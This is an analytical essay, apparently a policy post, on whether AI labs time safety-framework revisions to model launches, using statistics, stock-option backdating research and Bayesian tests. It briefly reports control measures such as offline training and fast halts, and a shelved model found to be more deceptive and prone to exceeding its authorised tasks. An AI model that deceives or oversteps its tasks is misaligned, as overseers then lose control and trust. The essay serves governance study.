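4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They are more demanding than version 2 of the framework, under which the company mainly reviews models before release. They also give several executives a veto, whereas version 2 lets the chief executive make every final decision and does not let the Safety Advisory Group block one. The two documents would conflict if the chief executive wanted to continue a training run that the head of safety had vetoed.

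In November, OpenAI added more safeguards. It now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A 35-second limit is easier to test than a promise of sufficient safeguards, so it would be a useful addition to the framework.

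It matters where OpenAI puts its rules because the framework has a formal procedure for changes, while OpenAI has not committed to a comparable one for practices described only in a blog post. OpenAI could stop following such a practice without revising anything, and a comparison of framework versions would not show the change.

California law may not close this gap. The state can fine large developers that break their own published frameworks, but OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with that law. Its processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and to some internal models where the risk comes from the model evading oversight. The rule about halting development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator might find it difficult to enforce.

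### Stricter practice, weaker rules

On a favourable view of the Astra launch, OpenAI found a danger, announced it within a day and made real sacrifices to deal with it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, partly because of its cyber abilities, so the claim is true only of slowing development. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including attempts to fix security flaws.

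Outsiders cannot calculate how many days the safety work delayed Astra, because OpenAI did not give a planned release date in its August announcements. OpenAI launched the model 27 days after first raising the possibility of Critical capabilities, a short time to design, install and test safeguards for a new level of danger. Some of the work had begun earlier, in response to the breach.

Critics argue that a safety framework should specify what a dangerous model requires before the developer has a launch at stake. OpenAI did not set its requirements for Critical models until Astra was nearly ready, so it chose the standard and judged whether it had met it while standing to gain from deciding that it had. It may have chosen well, but it had committed to nothing more definite than "sufficiently minimize", so it is hard to imagine a result that would clearly have required it to delay the launch.

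OpenAI had good reason not to rush out a complete rewrite. It was still learning from the breach, and a new framework published in the last days of August would have raised the same suspicions as Anthropic's footnote before Claude Opus 4. But before restarting the large training run on 28 August, OpenAI could have published a short amendment stating what safeguards a Critical cyber model needs and how well they must work. Anthropic's footnote shows that a developer can revise one passage without rewriting everything else. The amendment would have tightened the framework and let critics compare Astra's results with its requirements.

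The critics are therefore right about the rules, even though OpenAI's safeguards became stricter. The company foresaw in April 2025 that it would need a Critical standard, but it reached the threshold, restarted training and launched the model without publishing one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

On the day OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

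This is better evidence of restraint than the September launch. OpenAI kept its standard and gave up a planned release, although version 2 did not clearly require it to. The framework lists good alignment as one of several claims that can support a release, but it sets no pass mark, and OpenAI could have argued that its monitoring made up for the model's behaviour.

However, like the standard for Critical safeguards, that standard is not public, and outsiders do not know which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed or by how much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The company said that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that the newer model met the standard its predecessor had failed. If OpenAI had lowered the standard between the two models, there would be no published revision whose timing outsiders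 could check.

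## How often revisions and launches coincide by chance

Anthropic put seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between October 2024 and May 2026, and three of them came eight days or less before a major launch. If the company had picked its revision dates at random, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of three or more falling that soon before a launch. This figure depends heavily on the cutoff, and rises to 12% if the limit is seven days instead of eight. Even a very low figure would show only that the dates were not random, which is to be expected when a company plans both its revisions and its launches.

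### The dates

A launch counts as major below if it gave anyone outside Anthropic the most capable model the company had offered so far. This includes the limited release of Mythos Preview but excludes models weaker than one already released, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Revision dates are the effective dates in Anthropic's changelog.

| Anthropic launch | Days since previous launch | Revisions in between, with lead time |
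|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | – | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 108 | None |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 124 | 2.0 (7 days) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 125 | None |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | 2.1 (52 days), 2.2 (8 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 75 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 55 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 56 | None |
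| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 61 | 3.0 (42 days), 3.1 (5 days) |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 63 | 3.2 (41 days), 3.3 (14 days) |

Version 3.4, from July 2026, falls after the last of these launches, so the main calculation leaves it out.

OpenAI has revised its framework only once, on 15 April 2025, one day before it launched o3. Because OpenAI releases so many intermediate models, it makes more sense to count only the first of each series: GPT-4o (13 May 2024), o1-preview (12 September 2024), GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025), o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026). GPT-4.5 and o3 were 48 days apart, so a random date between them had about a 2% chance of falling on the last day before o3 and a 17% chance of falling in the last eight days. One revision is too few to show whether OpenAI tends to time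 revisions to launches.

### The base rate

The more often a company launches models, the more likely a revision is to land just before a launch by chance. If a company launches a model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has a 13% chance (8 in 60) of falling in the eight days before a launch. If it launches one every 30 days, the chance is 27%.

Anthropic had 11 major launches in the 891 days from 1 January 2024 to 9 June 2026, an average of one every 81 days. The eight-day windows before these launches cover 88 days, so a revision made on a random date would have a 9.9% chance of falling in one. Anthropic made seven revisions, so about 0.7 would be expected to fall in a window by chance, and three did.

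The binomial formula gives the probability of a result at least that extreme. If each of n revisions independently has a chance p of being close, the probability that exactly k are close is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k revisions out of n. For n = 7 and p = 0.099, the probability is 48.3% for no close revisions, 37.0% for one and 12.2% for two, which leaves 2.5% for three or more.

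### How the answer moves

The result depends heavily on the length of the window.

| Window before a launch | Chance for one random revision | Revisions that close | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6.2% | 1 of 7 | 36% |
| 7 days | 8.6% | 2 of 7 | 12% |
| 8 days | 9.9% | 3 of 7 | 2.5% |
| 14 days | 17.3% | 4 of 7 | 2.0% |
| 30 days | 37.0% | 4 of 7 | 23% |
| 52 days | 64.2% | 7 of 7 | 4.5% |

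Eight days is a suspicious choice of window because it is exactly the lead time of version 2.2, the revision that drew the most criticism. People who choose a window after seeing the dates tend to choose one just wide enough to include the interesting cases. If seven lead times are spread at random over an 81-day gap, an analyst who tries every window will find one with a probability of 2.0% or less about 9% of the time. Because the 9% figure corrects for the choice of window, it is a fairer summary of Anthropic's dates than 2.5%, and by the usual statistical standards it is weak evidence against chance.

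The definition of a major launch matters as much. Counting only new generations and new tiers (Claude 3, Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Fable 5) leaves two close revisions and a probability of 2.4%, almost the same as before. But removing just Mythos Preview from the original list, because only selected organisations could use it, raises the probability to 12%. A rule that counts general releases would then have to include weaker models such as Opus 4.8, which could create new close pairs.

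Counting every model would weaken the test further. If Anthropic launched something every 30 days, there would be a 28% chance that at least three of the seven revisions fell close to a launch by coincidence. For OpenAI, the gaps could be even shorter. Its *Safety* news page lists a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026 and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber ten days later, on 5 November. If both count as launches, eight of those ten days are "just before a launch".

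The choice of revisions also changes the result:

- With only the two full rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, one of two is close, which has a 19% probability.
- Without version 3.2, which changed no threshold or safeguard, three of six are close, and the probability falls to 1.5%.
- With version 3.4 as an eighth revision, and the same base rate, the probability is 3.7% if no major launch followed within eight days and 0.5% if one did.

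Adding OpenAI's revision to Anthropic's seven would also lower the figure to about 0.5%. But OpenAI's revision drew attention because it came a day before a launch, so including it would bias the test.

### Why random dates are a poor comparison

The binomial calculation assumes that the revisions were independent, but some clearly were not. Anthropic wrote version 3.1 partly because readers had found version 3.0 ambiguous. The four versions between February and May 2026 may therefore be closer to one long revision than to four separate trials, which would make the effective sample even smaller than seven.

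The calculation also assumes a steady rate of launches. Anthropic's launches were about 110 days apart before Claude Opus 4 and about 64 days apart afterwards, and most of its revisions came in the faster period. If each revision's chance of falling close to a launch depends on the gap between launches it fell into, the probability of three or more close revisions rises from 2.5% to 3.2%. The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 could have the opposite effect, because any revision during a long pause will have a long lead time, whatever prompted the revision.

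Most launches, including seven of Anthropic's 11 and five of the six OpenAI launches listed above, had no framework revision since the previous launch. Critics and journalists have less reason to write about these launches, and mostly notice revisions that come just before one. After version 2.2, Anthropic did not revise its policy for 286 days, during which it released five major models, beginning with Claude Opus 4. Revising the framework was evidently not a routine step before each launch. The revisions that did come shortly before a launch may still have been made to allow it, since a company would need to loosen a rule only when the rule would block a launch.

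### What stock options had that frameworks lack

Researchers have used suspicious dates to uncover misconduct before. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award, so the option is worth more if the price that day is low. *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (Lie, 2005) examined 5,977 awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002.

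Lie compared each company's share returns with those a standard model predicted from movements in the wider market. For the 1,668 awards that did not follow a yearly schedule, shares fell about 3% relative to the prediction in the 30 trading days before the award, then rose about 2% in the next ten days and almost another 2% in the following 20. The pattern was much weaker for scheduled awards, whose dates were harder to choose.

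Executives might have timed the awards this well by using inside knowledge of their own companies. Lie therefore looked at the part of the returns that came from the whole market, and compared each award with five random dates at the same company. Market-wide returns were also unusually low before the awards and unusually high after them. Few executives can forecast the whole market over a few days, so Lie concluded that companies had probably backdated at least some of the awards, meaning that they looked back and chose a day when the price was low.

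A change in the law then provided a better test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until after the company's financial year ended to report an award. From that date, they had two business days. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) examined 3,735 unscheduled awards made under the new rule. In the last years of the old rule, abnormal returns had been about six times larger in the week before an award, and five times larger in the week after, than under the new rule. The pattern disappeared for awards reported within one day but persisted for those reported later. About a fifth of executives missed the two-day deadline, and their awards showed the pattern more strongly.

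Heron and Lie (2009) later estimated how common the practice was in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*. If nobody manipulates the dates, about half of awards should be followed by a lower stock return in the next 20 trading days than in the 20 days before. If the actual fraction is q, an estimated 1 − 2q of awards were manipulated. They applied this method to 39,888 awards and estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6% of them. For unscheduled awards at the market price, the estimate fell from 23.0% before the two-day rule to 10.0% after it. Among the later awards, it was 7.0% for those reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late.

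Lie had warned that the method was little use for proving individual cases. Proving those required investigations like the one at the software company Mercury Interactive, which found 49 backdated awards. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under official investigation.

The option studies had thousands of award dates and a stock price for every trading day, so researchers could calculate what an executive gained from each date. Nobody can calculate a comparable gain from launching a model under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy instead of version 2.1. More importantly, the timing of the awards tracked market movements that executives could hardly have predicted, which suggested that the dates were chosen in hindsight. A developer knows its own launch schedule, so it can release a revision eight days before a launch without hindsight or deception.

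Even with this better evidence, the comparison with random dates was controversial. Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues compared it to assuming that a company picks award dates the way Powerball picks winning numbers. The objection is stronger for safety frameworks, because developers have obvious and legitimate reasons to finish their rules before a launch.

Heron and Lie's before-and-after comparison suggests a simple test that doesn't require choosing a time window. A revision on a random date is as likely to fall nearer the previous launch as the next one. Of Anthropic's seven revisions, versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3 were nearer the next launch, and versions 2.1, 3.0 and 3.2 were nearer the previous one. By chance alone, at least four of seven revisions would fall nearer the next launch half the time. The test finds no general tendency to revise late in the gap between launches, but it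 can miss a real pattern because it doesn't measure how close each revision was to a launch.

### Studies that track the versions

A better test would need many more revisions and a record of what each one changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists the versions of Anthropic's policy by month, which is too coarse to measure lead times in days. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but they mostly assessed each framework at a single point. They observed that without changelogs, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it.

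Automated trackers record exact dates but can also flag minor edits. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 4 September 2026, the day after Astra's launch. OpenAI had only replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face breach with a link to Astra's safety overview. A study that counted every edit as a revision would have recorded a framework revision one day after the launch.

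*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most systematic study so far, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 files in all. It traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each one became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same. It then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

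Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index similarly said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Zhu found that the companies' accounts failed to fully identify 64% of material changes and gave no hint of 30%. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but the shares they gave no hint of were nearly the same for both. There were exceptions, such as Meta's changelog, which states the new rule for High models that its launch-day post left out.

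AI models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, and no human coded the changes independently of the author. The second coders, also AI models, agreed closely with the final codes on the direction of changes but much less on whether companies had announced them. The results on direction are therefore safer to use.

Zhu also found that developers had replaced nine files with changed text under the same web address or version label, which is the closest parallel to backdating. Two of the changes were material. A reader who saw only the label would think the old text was still in force. Anthropic's promise to publish and log every change by its effective date would prevent this if the company always follows through.

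California's disclosure law does not require companies to list every changed commitment, so it does not provide a test like the two-day rule. By Zhu's stricter standard, companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect.

Zhu's counts allow a rough check of whether revisions close to launches were more likely to weaken commitments, a question Zhu did not examine. The table combines these counts with the lead times of six revisions. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

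| Revision | Days before the next major launch | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 7 | 47 | 10 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 42 | 56 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 57 | 17 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | At least 138 | 6 | 10 |

Weakenings made up 78% of these changes in the three revisions within eight days of a launch and 79% in the other three, so there is no sign that developers weaken more of their commitments when a launch is near. But this comparison weights every commitment equally, and a company that wants to get one model past one rule needs to change only that rule. Zhu did not trace version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which changed a single footnote.

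## Telling preparation from accommodation

A revision shortly before a launch is about equally consistent with preparation and accommodation. The developer has a reason to finish the new text before the launch whether it has learned from the upcoming model or needs easier rules for it, so evidence that the timing was deliberate does little to explain why the developer revised. The content of the changes is better evidence, especially if the model would have failed the old requirements.

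### How much a date is worth

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds equal the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider initially considers accommodation and preparation equally likely, and thinks a revision would come shortly before a launch with probability 0.6 under accommodation and 0.5 under preparation. If a revision does come shortly before a launch, the odds become 1.2 to 1 in favor of accommodation, and its probability rises from 50% to about 55%.

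The outsider then learns that the revision loosened a rule the model would otherwise have failed. The probability of this is 0.7 under accommodation but only 0.1 under preparation, because under preparation the old rule would have to be mistaken in exactly the way that would have made this model fail. The likelihood ratio of 7 raises the odds of accommodation to 8.4 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

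| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Close timing | 1.2 | 55% |
| A loosening the model needed | 7 | 88% |
| Both | 8.4 | 89% |
| Close timing, but no loosening the model needed | 0.4 | 29% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true, but they probably aren't. A developer usually discovers that a model will fail a rule when the model is nearly finished, so a loosening needed for the model will tend to come late even if the rule was mistaken. If close timing then has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, it doesn't help tell them apart, and the result is 88% instead of 89%.

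The starting odds matter much more. Someone who starts by giving accommodation a 10% chance ends at 48% after seeing both pieces of evidence. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, started with much higher odds. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled telling people for years that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. An employee who trusted the company could reason just as carefully about the same revision and reach a different conclusion.

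### Six tests

| Test | Preparation predicts | Accommodation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Did the revision loosen the rules? | A tightening, or changes in both directions | A loosening, perhaps of a single clause |
| Would the model have failed the old text? | Usually not | Yes, or the developer feared so |
| Did the developer announce the change well ahead? | Often | Seldom, because the need appears late |
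| Did it disclose and explain the change? | Yes, with the evidence behind it | Vaguely or not at all |
| Did the capability decision come first? | Yes, under the old text | No, the decision waits for the new text |
| Did the change last and bind a later model? | Yes, even at a cost | No, or the developer loosens it again when the next model needs it |

The second test is the most informative and the hardest for outsiders to apply. It overlaps with the first, because a model can need a revision only if that revision loosened something. Multiplying the six ratios as if they were independent would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

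The fifth test concerns the formal decision, which can come weeks after staff first see worrying results. A developer that revises its framework before seeing any results cannot be reacting to them. If it revises afterward, the change could be either preparation or accommodation, and it matters whether the responsible people applied the old rule and recorded their decision or waited until an easier rule was in force.

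Disclosing a revision is weaker evidence of preparation than it seems, because a company can openly loosen its rules to accommodate a model. A revision's persistence is also weak evidence on its own, since a loosened rule can be permanent. Persistence counts in the developer's favour mainly if the new rule later makes the developer give something up.

The table applies the tests to revisions that may have loosened a framework, and to Astra, for which OpenAI had no new text. "None known" means that no public notice of the change is known.

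| Revision and model | Looser? | Would the model have failed the old text? | Announced ahead? | Explained? | Decision first, under the old text? | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Led to ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic 2.1, Claude Opus 4 | Mixed | Unknown, because of the promised ASL-4 tests | In part | In part | Unknown | No model crossed its new thresholds |
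| Anthropic 2.2, Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Unknown | None known | Yes, except for what prompted it | Unknown | Lasted nine months; no known constraint |
| OpenAI version 2, o3 | Mostly | Probably not | Yes, 67 days | In part | Unknown | Required High safeguards for ChatGPT agent |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro | Mixed | Unknown, but probably no bar to launch | Unknown | In part | No | Unknown |
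| Anthropic 3.0, Mythos Preview | Mixed | Probably not, but later models might | None known | Yes, at length | No | Required Risk Reports; no known delay |
| Meta, April 2026, Muse Spark | Mixed | Launch probably allowed; wider staff access perhaps not | None known | In part | Unknown | Required safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Anthropic 3.3, Claude Fable 5 | Mostly | Launch allowed; classification uncertain | None known | Briefly | Unknown | Anthropic found no model above the threshold in August |
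| xAI, June 2026, no particular model | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic 3.4, models in the August report | Yes | Probably not | None known | Yes | No | In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to build |
| OpenAI, no new text, Astra | No change | On a strict reading, development had to halt | Rewrite announced, but not published | In part, in blog posts | Yes | Unknown |

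Of the broad rewrites, OpenAI's second version looks most like preparation. It removed a good deal, but the company gave notice, o3 probably didn't need the changes, and the new rules soon required work on another system. Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.3 look most like accommodation, because each narrowed a rule that was about to matter for a particular model. Outsiders don't know whether the old rule would have produced a different result in either case, so the ratio of 7 in the invented example would be too high for these two revisions.

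Only Astra has a clear yes for the capability decision. OpenAI applied the April 2025 Critical threshold to Astra even though it had already announced a rewrite. OpenAI therefore probably did not adjust the threshold for Astra, but this does not show whether it followed the old text's rule about halting development.

An "unknown" should count only slightly against a company. Anthropic could have security reasons for not saying which insiders its controls would stop, although the date of a capability decision from May 2025 is less likely to still be sensitive.

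### The case for revising late

A developer that writes a rule before the relevant models exist has to guess which abilities will be dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards will work. It will often guess wrong, and the first model to come near the threshold may provide the first real evidence of its mistakes. If the developer refused to revise the rule then, it would be ignoring the best information available.

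Supporters of if-then commitments expected the frameworks to be revised. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. The opening paragraph of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment" and said that the governance of risk should be "iterative".

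Keeping a bad rule can also make a company less safe. Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its literal terms and neglect its purpose. He worried that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of the weights had taken effort from many small, dull improvements to its general security. A developer that could never relax a requirement would have to live with such mistakes. Karnofsky wanted it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard.

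This is a strong argument for allowing late revisions, but it depends on the approaching model showing what the new rule should be, which often doesn't happen. Anthropic learned from its models, for example, that its old biology tests were no longer enough to rule out danger. That is a reason to replace the tests, but not by itself a reason to require less protection.

The developer also learns the most about its rule when it has the most to gain from relaxing it. Its staff may be right that the threshold is badly set, but that incentive makes it hard for them to judge their own reasons, and outsiders can't easily check those reasons before the launch.

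### A promise that yields when it binds

The opposing argument is that a commitment is useful only when it makes a developer do something it would rather not do. A rule against releasing a dangerous model has no effect while every model is harmless. If the developer rewrites the rule whenever a model would fail it, the rule never prevents a release, even if each rewrite has good reasons.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today may not be the best one to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

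Their two-period model shows what goes wrong. Let x₁ be people's decisions in the first period, π₂ the policy in the second, and S a measure of how well things turn out for society. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the policymaker chooses π₂ only for its effects from then on. The best plan at the start also takes account of

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (total effect of x₁ on S).

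The first factor is how much the policy people expect changes their earlier decisions. The second is how much those decisions matter, directly and through what people do later. The two ways of choosing a policy agree only if one of the factors is zero.

For a safety framework, π₂ is the developer's decision whether to keep its rule when a model doesn't meet it. The earlier decisions include where researchers work, how urgently staff build safeguards, and whether legislators wait to act. People have made those decisions by the time the model is ready, and the developer sees only the drawbacks of delaying release.

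People did make such decisions. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later defended its ASL-4 thresholds, had written that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and the probability stood at about 0% by April 2026.

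Nobody in the flood-plain example acts in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers should not have discretion even if they are not "stupid or evil", because choosing what is best at each moment can still lead to a worse result overall. Accommodation can likewise come from people who sincerely believe that launching the model is best for the world, but their sincerity doesn't help anyone who relied on the rule.

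A revisable commitment can still constrain a company somewhat. Karnofsky credited Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work, partly because the company had declared the goal publicly and would have been embarrassed to miss it. Habryka doubted that the result was worth much. He estimated that about ten hours of effort would still defeat any model's protections, but said he had thought about the question for only about five hours.

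The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a company will give up to avoid embarrassment. Embarrassment can make a company spend money and staff time on safeguards, but the history of version 3.0 suggests that it is not enough to make a company give up its place at the frontier, which the old promise to pause might have required.

Even the critics rarely wanted Anthropic to keep a bad rule. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also preferred an open retreat to "silently changing the RSP right before a release".

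The economic argument doesn't require permanent rules either. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules help because they make policymakers' announcements credible. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, so that everyone would notice a deviation, and wanted rules to change slowly except in emergencies. Their model assumes that policymakers know the effects of their actions and agree on the goal. The people who wrote the first safety frameworks had neither that knowledge nor that agreement, so they need more freedom to correct mistakes than the model allows. If revisions took effect only after the next launch, they could still make those corrections but would have much less temptation to change the rules to suit that launch.

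### Mixed motives

A revision can be both preparation and accommodation. Karnofsky said that version 3.0 was primarily a response to design flaws. He also said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, thresholds that would have been very burdensome under the old policy. Either reason could have been enough on its own, so we don't need to decide which was the real one.

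Larkspur, the hypothetical company introduced at the start, shows how the motives can be separated in principle. Its model broke into 12 mock networks, and the company raised its threshold from 10 to 15. If the engineers' evidence about outdated software justified a threshold of only 12, the model would still have reached it. The engineers' discovery would then explain the increase from 10 to 12, and the promised launch date would explain the rest.

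So it helps to ask of each clause whether the developer would have made the same change, to the same extent and at the same time, if the model had passed under the old text. A revision can contain forty sensible changes and one made only so that a model would pass, and a single verdict on the whole document would hide that one change. The Bayesian example also suits individual clauses better than whole documents, because it treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive.

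### Records and rules that would settle more

Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new rules for taxes, spending and the money supply take effect. That is far too long for AI, because Anthropic has released a major model about every 64 days since Claude Opus 4, and a mistaken rule would stay in place for about eleven launches. But a 60-day delay only for changes that loosen the rules would have moved version 2.2 from 14 May to 13 July 2025, and Claude Opus 4 would have launched under the old footnote unless Anthropic had postponed the launch.

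Anthropic's policy currently requires it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which can mean no advance notice. California gives companies 30 days after a change to publish it. Requiring notice before a change would sometimes keep a useful model off the market because of a faulty test, and it would need an exception for emergencies, which a company could abuse. The notice should also include the new wording. OpenAI gave 67 days' notice that it would rewrite its framework, but outsiders could not comment on clauses they had not seen.

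With each launch, a developer could publish the date it first saw results near a threshold, the date of its formal decision and the framework version it used. This would take little work, and OpenAI has already published its two decision dates for Astra. Competitors might learn something about the pace of development from these dates, so a developer could give the most sensitive ones to an auditor at the time and publish them later. Anthropic already commissions a review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and the reviewer could check the dates against internal records.

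Recording only the date of the formal decision would give staff a reason to postpone the decision. The date of the first worrying result is harder to manipulate because the test leaves a record.

Developers could assess the first model launched after a revision under both the old and new versions of every changed clause, then publish both results and explain any difference. For Google's cyber threshold or Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, this would show whether the revision changed the model's result, which outsiders can't determine. The developer would sometimes have to repeat expensive tests it no longer trusts, and a failed result on a bad test could mislead the public. Limiting the requirement to one model and the changed clauses would keep the cost down.

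*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a more radical proposal, that developers act as though they had written commitments several years ago. The post imagines a 2020 rule requiring them to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour, and argues that models have now done these things or come close. This is a useful check on how far expectations have drifted, but it has two problems that a framework actually in force avoids: the conditions were chosen after seeing what models can do, and nobody knows what safeguards a developer in 2020 would have accepted as sufficient.

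**Outside approval of loosenings.** Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the framework but doesn't need its consent. Giving the trust a veto over any loosening would be a small formal change with a large practical effect. GovAI similarly proposed that Anthropic's board should have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, though a company's own board isn't really an outside body. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The framework's wording would then matter less, because the developer would no longer judge whether it had met its own standard.

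Suitable approvers are hard to find. They would need access to secret information. Karnofsky also pointed out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He thought government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on one firm's practices. Someone other than the developer would also have to help decide which changes loosen a framework, since Anthropic called its insider footnote a minor revision.

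A veto would also affect what developers write in the first place. If a company needs permission to relax a number but not to interpret a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", it has a reason to avoid numbers. An approver would therefore need some authority over vague rules as well as loosened ones, which would begin to resemble regulation. The Carnegie Endowment primer predicted that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation, because voluntary promises would not stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".
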